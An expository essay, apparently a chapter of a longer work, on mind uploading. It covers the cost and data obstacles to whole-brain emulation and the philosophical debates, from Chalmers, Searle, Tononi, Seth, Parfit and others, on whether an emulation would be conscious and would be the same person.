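The projected price assumes much faster progress than in the past. From 1986 to 2025, the cost per neuron halved about every five years, and at that rate it would not reach $1 until about 2060. To get there by 2030, it would have to halve every nine months. AI offers some reason to expect faster progress. Correcting tracing errors takes a great deal of human work, and the latest software makes at least ten times fewer errors of some important kinds. By Mineault's account, the first version of the FlyWire map took 33 person-years of labour. At the same pace per neuron, a human brain would take about 20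 million person-years.

Even $1 per neuron might be too optimistic for a human brain, because human neurons are larger and more complicated than those of flies and fish larvae. By the summary's figures, a human brain has about 30 times as much tissue per neuron as a fly's, and all of it has to be imaged under a microscope. The largest human sample imaged so far is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. Researchers identified roughly 16,000 neurons in it but had fully checked only 104.

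The images would also be hard to store. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a whole human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (2 to 2.8 billion terabytes). The best compression they cite, 128-fold, would still leave 16 to 22 million terabytes.

These sums would pay for a wiring map but not the recordings and experiments that show how the neurons behave. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so more money and staff could speed up progress considerably. The summary suggests that emulating a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fly's, would cost at most a few hundred million dollars.

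### Why faster chips are not the main obstacle

Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory and the connections between chips limit simulations of mammalian brains more than processing speed does. They estimate that each neuron in a simplified mouse model needs 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. The table applies these figures to the human brain, assuming that human neurons need no more than mouse neurons. It counts chips that have 288 gigabytes of memory, like Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, and run at 10^15 FLOP/s, which is below the Blackwell Ultra's maximum speed.

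| What the simulation needs | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Chips to do the arithmetic | 1 | 26 to 344 |
| Memory | 1 to 2 terabytes | 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes |
| Chips to hold the memory | 4 to 8 | about 4,500 to 9,000 |

Even though real programs run well below a chip's peak speed, a simulation of a human brain would need many times more chips for memory than for arithmetic. The chips would also have to exchange spikes constantly, because one neuron may connect to thousands of others on many chips. Each spike has to arrive before the simulation reaches the moment when it takes effect, so faster processors would only spend more of their time waiting.

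The summary names data, not hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better emulations, and says that the ability to collect it has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. More memory and faster connections cannot make up for measurements that nobody has made. Brain recording has improved faster since 2008, by about 100-fold in total, or about 15-fold per decade. By comparison, the computing power that a dollar buys grows about 54-fold in a decade at Epoch AI's rate of 49 per cent a year.

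Recording is also limited by how far light penetrates the brain, which is less than a millimetre with current methods. Microscopes can record neurons throughout a worm or zebrafish larva, but only in the outer part of a mouse's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning how neurons' structure determines their function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, then using that to infer from structure how neurons in larger brains behave. The plan could fail if human neurons follow rules that fly and fish neurons don't.

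All this weakens the argument from computing power where it relies on uploading. Moravec and Kurzweil could estimate when hardware would match the brain, but that date is little help in predicting when anyone will have the data to run on it. A single graphics chip is already powerful enough to simulate an insect's entire nervous system, yet no faithful emulation of an insect exists.

Cheaper computing helps indirectly by improving the AI that traces neurons and fits models to recordings. Much more capable AI might also design and run the missing experiments. But then human-level machines built by other methods might well come before the first human emulation, so uploading would result from such machines rather than be the way to create them.

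### Could anyone recover memories from a preserved brain?

Some people hope to have their brains preserved until emulation becomes possible. This can work only if the preserved brain still contains whatever physically stored the person's memories. In 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists on this question (*What are memories made of?*, 2025). They asked about aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which fixes a brain with chemicals before storing it at very low temperature, and told respondents to assume that the procedure had worked perfectly.

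The median respondent gave a 41 per cent chance that such a brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. Respondents disagreed sharply, with answers clustered around 10 per cent and 75 per cent. They gave a 40 per cent chance that an emulation based on a preserved brain could reproduce the original animal's long-term memories. This rose to 62 per cent if researchers had also recorded the animal's brain cells while it was alive, which fits the view that structure alone leaves out something important.

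About 70 per cent agreed that long-term memories depend mainly on the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses, but they did not agree on how detailed a scan would have to be. Some findings are hard to explain by synapses alone. For example, the tiny bumps on neurons that carry many synapses can disappear in the cold and return in the same places after warming. If memories survive this, something else must record where the bumps belong.

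The survey is better evidence of disagreement than of the true odds. The researchers got responses from only 7 per cent of the general neuroscientists they reached and 12 per cent of the memory specialists. The invitation did not mention brain preservation, though, so enthusiasts were less likely to be especially eager to take part. Respondents also judged an ideal procedure, whereas a real brain often deteriorates for some time after blood flow stops.

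The median respondent expected the first emulation of *C. elegans* around 2045, of a mouse around 2065 and of a human around 2125. In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported a much shorter estimate of three to eight years for a zebrafish or fruit fly and a few decades for a human. Definitions may explain part of the difference. In the survey, an emulation had to behave indistinguishably from the original, while Zanichelli and colleagues, one of whom works at the institute, treat accuracy as a separate question. Neuroscientists in the survey gave a human emulation only a 10 per cent chance by about 2075, half a century after the date by which Moravec expected a $1,000 machine to match the brain.

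## Would an uploaded mind be conscious, and would it be you?

Even if researchers overcome these obstacles and build an emulation that remembers a person's whole life and reacts to everything as that person would, it might experience nothing. It might be conscious but be someone new, who wrongly remembers having had a biological brain. Or it might be the same conscious person but go insane because it has no body. To survive by uploading, a person would need the emulation to be conscious, to be the same person and to stay sane, and faster computers cannot bring that about.

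### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

A being is conscious, in the sense that matters here, if it feels like something to be that being. No instrument detects this. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, still argues that a perfect emulation would be conscious. He favours functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another and not on what they are made of. His argument imagines an operation that replaces a brain gradually:

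1. A tiny device takes the place of one neuron. It responds to every input exactly as the neuron would have, so the rest of the brain carries on as before.
2. Surgeons repeat this until no neurons are left. The person behaves normally throughout and keeps saying that they are conscious.
3. During the operation, consciousness must either vanish suddenly, fade gradually or remain.
4. If it vanished suddenly, one replacement would have to switch it off. Should that happen when surgeons replace a large component, they could replace its parts one by one instead, and then the parts of those parts. In the end, all of a person's experience would depend on a single neuron or something even smaller, which is very hard to believe.
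5. If it faded, someone halfway through might see only in black and white but still describe colours perfectly and believe that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it implausible that a conscious being could be so wrong about its own experience.
6. Consciousness therefore probably remains, even when the whole brain is artificial.

Chalmers concludes that systems with the same pattern of causes and effects have the same experiences. He thinks consciousness therefore carries over to a simulation that preserves this pattern, just as a simulated computer really is a computer. Wetness does not carry over, so a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet.

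The philosopher Ned Block objected that the neuron-replacement argument begs the question (Seth, 2025, *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*). If consciousness depends on living tissue, it would change as the tissue was replaced, and the person might not notice. Asking them would not reveal the change, because each device copies its neuron's output, including the signals that control speech, so the person would report being conscious whatever had happened. Putting the neurons back would not reveal it either, because the restored brain would have the same memories of the operation whether or not consciousness had changed.

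People can be wrong about their own experience. Some patients with damage to the visual cortex are blind but insist that they can see. Those patients walk into furniture, whereas the person in Chalmers's example would describe a painting correctly while seeing little or nothing. That would be much stranger than any known disorder, but it isn't a contradiction, so the argument makes functionalism more plausible without proving it.

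### Searle's water pipes

The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that no machine understands anything merely by running the right program. In his best-known example, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. He receives questions in Chinese, uses the rules to match the symbols with other symbols, and sends out answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding a word. Searle concluded that following rules for handling symbols is not enough to understand what they mean.

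He then considered a program that reproduced the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, much as an emulation would. He imagined the man running it by opening and closing valves in a vast system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The system would produce the right answers, but Searle thought that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. In his view, an emulation would copy the sequence of a brain's activity without the physical powers that produce a mind, just as a simulated fire burns nothing down. He accepted that Martians with a different chemistry might think, and that a machine might too if it had the same powers as a brain.

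The usual reply is that the whole system understands Chinese even if the man, who is only one part of it, does not. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either. Searle answered that the man could memorise the whole system, run it in his head, and still not understand Chinese.

If 10^14 spikes cross the brain's synapses each second, which is within Carlsmith's range, the man in Searle's answer, turning one valve per second, would need about three million years to reproduce one second of a Chinese speaker's thought. Few people have reliable intuitions about a system like that. Searle also left it to scientists to discover which of the brain's powers produce understanding, so we can't use his argument to tell whether a particular machine has them.

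### Does the computer's physical structure matter?

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, gives a more definite answer. It identifies consciousness with a physical system's power over its own states. The theory's central quantity, Φ (phi), measures how much the whole system constrains its own past and future beyond what its parts would do separately. Inactive parts count too, because a silent neuron could have fired, and its silence affects the others.

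Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, applied the theory to a computer that simulates a human brain down to the biophysics of its synapses. They concluded that the simulation would not be conscious, just as simulating a giant star does not bend space-time around the computer. The computer's physical parts do affect one another, but quite differently from the way neurons do. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), the computer would probably divide into many small parts with no meaningful causal structure, whatever software it ran.

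Under the same theory, an artificial brain could be conscious as we are if its silicon parts physically affected one another much as neurons do. Whether an upload was conscious would then depend on its hardware. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes three small systems that perform the same function and go through the same overall states, but differ in their causal structure and therefore in the consciousness the theory assigns them.

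Tononi's theory has an odd implication for two versions of Chalmers's operation. In the first, silicon devices in the skull connect directly to one another. In the second, the devices send their signals by radio to a conventional computer, which does the processing. According to the theory, the patient might stay conscious in the first version and lose consciousness in the second, while behaving identically in both. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (Shanahan, 2015) uses gradual replacement to challenge what the theory implies about simulated brains.

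The unfolding argument, published in 2019, is a broader criticism. Engineers can turn a network with feedback loops into a longer chain without loops that gives the same outputs for the same inputs over any fixed period. On Tononi's theory, the chain has no consciousness, even if the original network has a lot. Both would get the same result on every behavioural test, so such tests cannot confirm the difference. Supporters of the theory answer that consciousness concerns what a system is, not what it does, and that a theory of consciousness should start from experience instead of behaviour.

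Calculating Φ exactly is also impractical for anything as large as a brain, because it requires comparing the whole system with the ways of dividing it up. Even the 302 neurons of *C. elegans* can be split into two groups in about 4 × 10^90 ways. The conclusion about large computers therefore rests on general reasoning and small examples. Chalmers has publicly asked for a better explanation of why conventional computers could not be conscious under this theory.

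### Does consciousness require life?

The neuroscientist Anil Seth suspects that only living things can be conscious. He starts from the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects its mistakes. Some of these signals come from inside the body, and predicting them helps the brain keep conditions such as blood pressure within safe limits. Seth thinks emotions and moods are how this regulation feels. The same need to stay alive extends down to single cells, which, unlike computers, continually rebuild their own parts.

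Seth also doubts that anyone could make the replacement neurons that Chalmers imagines. Neurons signal partly with nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes, so artificial ones would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. Some spikes also seem to protect the neuron from a build-up of harmful chemicals, which ties its signals to its metabolism. These are good reasons to expect neural replacement to be extremely difficult. They matter less for an emulation that runs entirely inside a computer, because the program can simulate the gas too, although this takes more computing.

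If Seth is right, a perfect emulation on an ordinary computer would behave like the original person but feel nothing. He thinks an artificial system might be conscious if it were in some relevant sense alive, and it wouldn't necessarily have to be made of carbon. He presents this view as a plausible alternative to functionalism, not as a proof. Part of his case relies on the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how living things resist disorder, whose larger claims scientists still dispute. Kleiner's *Defining Biological Naturalism* raises the separate problem that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If a machine could have them without being alive, consciousness would not require life.

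In a joint Nature comment of October 2026, Seth, Block and Tononi took a firmer line, calling consciousness in AI "extraordinarily unlikely", at least in today's kind of digital silicon systems (quoted in Science and Culture's *Common Sense from a Prestige Science Journal?*, 2026). Many AI researchers disagree. Schwitzgebel reports in *AI and Consciousness* that 70 per cent of the 582 AI researchers in a 2024 survey expected conscious AI by 2100, and 25 per cent expected it within ten years. Few of them are likely to be experts on consciousness, and the experts themselves have not agreed on a theory.

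### A copy made while the original lives

A conscious upload might still be a different person. An essay in the Taipei Times (2019) describes a scenario in which "Sim You" and "Bio You" live at the same time and meet over video chat. Both remember the same childhood, but they now have different experiences, and each has reason to want the same house.

Chalmers presents an argument for pessimism about whether a person would survive uploading. Suppose a machine scans a man called Dave without harming him and starts an upload, DigiDave. The man who leaves the scanner, BioDave, naturally regards himself as Dave and DigiDave as a copy. Now suppose the scan had destroyed Dave's brain. DigiDave would be the same program with the same memories. If he was not Dave when BioDave survived, it is hard to see how destroying the original brain could make him Dave. On this argument, destructive uploading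 would kill Dave and leave a very good replica.

Philosophers' responses depend on what they think survival requires:

- On biological views, a person survives only if the brain or the living body does. Dave therefore dies in the destructive scan.
- On psychological views, a person survives through the right sort of continuity of memories and other mental states. DigiDave has that continuity, but BioDave has it too. They cannot both be identical to Dave, because they would then have to be identical to each other.
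- On closest-continuer views, Dave survives as whichever later being continues him most closely. That is BioDave if he exists and DigiDave if he doesn't. The odd consequence is that whether DigiDave is Dave depends on what happened to somebody else's body.
- On branching views, Dave survives as both, like a road that forks.

A 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers asked about a machine that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter, though it did not ask about uploading. The results Chalmers gives count firm answers together with those that only leaned one way. On the "further fact" view, identity involves something beyond physical and psychological continuity, such as a soul.

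| View of personal identity | Share who held it | Of these, called the machine survival | Of these, called it death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 34% | 67% | 22% |
| Biological | 17% | 12% | 70% |
| Further fact | 12% | 33% | 47% |
| All respondents | – | 38% | 31% |

More than a fifth of those who favoured a psychological view still thought the machine would kill its user. Uploading also changes what the person is made of, so philosophers might well be less optimistic about it than about the machine.

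### One per cent a month

Chalmers also gives an argument for optimism. In his example, surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain with equivalent silicon circuits each month for 100 months. It seems absurd that he could die in any one month, when 99 per cent of his brain stays the same. If he survives each month, the person with a wholly artificial brain after 100 months must be Dave. Speeding up the operation from years to hours, and then to seconds, doesn't seem to change this. Replacing the whole brain at once is the limit of the same process, so Dave should survive that as well.

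Someone could reply that Dave dies gradually, as a heap of sand disappears grain by grain although no single grain makes the difference. Chalmers answers that the matter in our brains is replaced over the years anyway, and nobody thinks this slowly kills us. The comparison holds for molecules but not for cells, since most neurons last a lifetime.

He thinks pessimists should instead argue that the intermediate stages are necessary. Most people would call a ship the same ship after shipwrights replaced its planks over several years, but a duplicate built from scratch is a new ship. Perhaps a person likewise needs a chain of working brains, each mostly the same as the last, to remain the same person, and an instant upload breaks that chain.

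In 2012, the philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider raised a related objection, arguing that ordinary objects move through space along continuous paths. To survive a destructive scan, a person would have to jump from a skull to a computer, possibly on another continent, or to several computers at once if technicians copied the data. Massimo Pigliucci, another philosopher who replied to Chalmers, regarded destructive uploading as an expensive form of suicide. He doubted that an upload would be conscious at all, since simulating a brain might not produce consciousness, just as simulating photosynthesis produces no sugar.

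Replacement inside the skull avoids the sudden jump, but it does not fully solve the problem of copies. In the seventeenth century, the philosopher Thomas Hobbes asked what would happen if someone kept all of a ship's old planks and put them back together. Surgeons might do the same with Dave's neurons. After 100 months there would be one man with an artificial brain, who had been awake and living Dave's life throughout, and another with all of Dave's original neurons. Both would have a strong claim to be Dave.

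### Does it matter which one is you?

The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded from such cases in 1984 that psychological connection matters, rather than identity. Suppose surgeons could put each half of someone's brain into a different body, and both halves went on working. The original person cannot be identical to both resulting people. Yet if only one half had worked, we would happily say the person had survived, and having both work is hardly the same as death. The psychological connection can hold between one person now and two people later.

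On this view, Dave could look forward to DigiDave's life much as he looks forward to his own next year, even if DigiDave is not strictly Dave. Chalmers considers this the optimist's best reply to the case in which the original survives. It leaves practical questions open, such as which of them would own Dave's house.

It also offers little comfort to BioDave. If doctors tell him after the scan that he has a week to live, he will probably be frightened, even though DigiDave is in perfect health. Parfit's defenders can say that his fear is a habit from a world where nobody ever branched. Others will take the fear as evidence that something besides psychological connection matters.

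The physicist Mark Gubrud thinks the hope of uploading depends on an unstated belief in a soul. He quotes Moravec, who held that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, and that the rest is "mere jelly". Gubrud objects that believers in uploading always need a word like "pattern" for something that leaves the old brain and enters the new one, when a machine has only made a copy. He also rejects Moravec's claim that a patient whose brain was gradually replaced would feel no difference, because someone killed by a bomb faster than nerves can carry signals would feel no difference either.

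This argument works well against talk of "transferring" a mind, but less well against the idea that a person is a pattern. A novel is also a pattern that survives copying, and we can accept that without believing that novels have souls. But a novel can exist in a million copies at once, whereas we usually think of a person as one particular thing. Gubrud says that our idea of identity rests on no deeper fact than the continuous life of a single body. Parfit also denied that there was a deeper fact, but he took this as a reason to care less about identity.

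Chalmers has no settled view. He would be happy to upload gradually if the alternative were staying in an ever slower biological body, but he would hesitate before a destructive scan. His caution makes sense, since a mistake would kill him and the upload could never report it because it would believe that it was him.

### The body and its surroundings

In the 2011 essay that CodeProject reproduces, Stross called uploading "not obviously impossible unless you are a crude mind/body dualist". He suspected that the hardest part would be "the body and its interactions with its surroundings" rather than the mind. Evolution did not adapt us to live without a body. He also cited the biologist E. O. Wilson's biophilia hypothesis, that people have an inborn attraction to other living things. Stross expected this attraction to keep drawing uploaded people back to the real world, or to simulations they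 could not distinguish from it.

Stross quoted a passage joining sentences from different parts of Moravec's *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992) to show how badly people might fit into a world of software. The essay imagines uploaded humans living in a computer network alongside artificial minds. The artificial minds deal with data directly, while a human needs a simulated body and has to see other programs as animals or demons and accounts as piles of gold. Moravec compared such a person to a diver in a heavy suit "plodding along among a troupe of acrobatic dolphins". Maintaining these illusions takes computing power, so uploaded people who had to earn their living would be under pressure to give them up.

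Moravec thought an uploaded mind would need a body, at least at first, and proposed giving it a robot body or a simulated one. His reason was that people in sensory deprivation tanks begin to hallucinate after about 12 hours, according to his essay. He estimated that a brain would take up less than 10^15 bits, and supposed that a body and its immediate surroundings might need a thousand times as much, or 10^18. At the mid-2025 memory price of $3 per gigabyte, that comes to about $375,000 for the brain and $375 million with the body and surroundings. On these rough figures, Stross was right about which part is harder. But many people could share the same simulated surroundings, and a robot body would need none.

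The biologist Athena Andreadis thought Stross had conceded far too much, and responded by reprinting *Ghost in the Shell* (2009) on her blog Astrogator's Logs. Stross had suggested that only a dualist would rule out uploading, but Andreadis rules it out because she rejects dualism. She argues that if a mind is a product of one particular brain, it cannot move elsewhere. She called uploading an excellent way to leave "a clone-like descendant", but the original person would still die, and would be aware of dying, while the copy would immediately start to become someone different.

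Her argument shows that a mind needs a brain or something that does the same work, but not that it needs the same brain forever. She herself accepts that doctors might eventually renew a brain with neurons grown from stem cells, if they worked slowly enough to keep consciousness continuous and preserve the existing connections. Chalmers's operation follows the same plan with silicon instead of cells. The remaining disagreement is about whether silicon could do the work of neurons, which returns to the dispute about consciousness.

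Andreadis also warned that a brain without a body would malfunction. Much of the brain interprets signals from the body, and it can go badly wrong without their corrections, as when people feel pain in a limb they have lost. A good enough simulated body would supply those signals. She replied that recreating a whole world in this way belongs in "god territory", and that someone might still unplug the computer. It is unclear how good the simulation must be. People paralysed from the neck down remain recognisably themselves despite losing much of the feedback from their bodies, but they keep their hormones, their heartbeat and their sight and hearing.

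Moravec suggested that uploaded people might in time replace their simulated senses, and then their innermost thought processes, with more efficient programs. He wrote that the resulting mind could no longer count as human. Chalmers thinks the same person could survive such changes if they were gradual and each stage was psychologically continuous with the one before. Both may be right, since a person might stop being human and still be the same individual.

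Stross also predicted "a holy war to end holy wars". He argued that uploading contradicts the doctrine of an immortal soul, and that believers would fight for the hope that their dead relatives are in heaven. A commenter on the essay suggested that believers might see an upload as a soulless imitation, as a soul trapped in a box away from God, or as the whole person, which would mean there was never a soul to save.

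Uploading could well cause religious conflict, but a working upload would not disprove the existence of souls. A believer could say that the machine only behaves like the dead person, and no test of its behaviour could prove otherwise, for the same reason that no such test could settle the argument between Chalmers and Searle. One commenter, who believed in souls, wrote that Christianity had long accepted the idea of intelligent beings without them, such as the dwarfs of legend. Other readers doubted that uploading would weaken religion much, since medical science has not stopped people from making pilgrimages to Lourdes.

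### What follows for the singularity

The argument from computing power requires machines that can do what people do. If an emulation of a chip designer designed chips as well as she did, it would meet this requirement even if it felt nothing and she had died in the scanner. Searle, Tononi and Koch all allow that a machine without a mind might behave like a person, so their objections do not rule out such an emulation.

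Seth thinks intelligence is mostly a matter of doing things, so a sufficiently accurate simulation of it may be real intelligence, just as a chess program really does play a kind of chess. But he leaves open the possibility that some abilities depend so closely on living tissue that no computer could reproduce them well enough. If so, emulations would fall short of people in ability as well as feeling, and uploading might not lead to human-level machines.

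Views about consciousness could still determine whether the legal restrictions Stross foresaw would cover emulations. A government that agreed with Chalmers might ban a company from starting a thousand copies of the chip designer each morning and deleting them each night, while a government that agreed with Seth would have much less reason to interfere.
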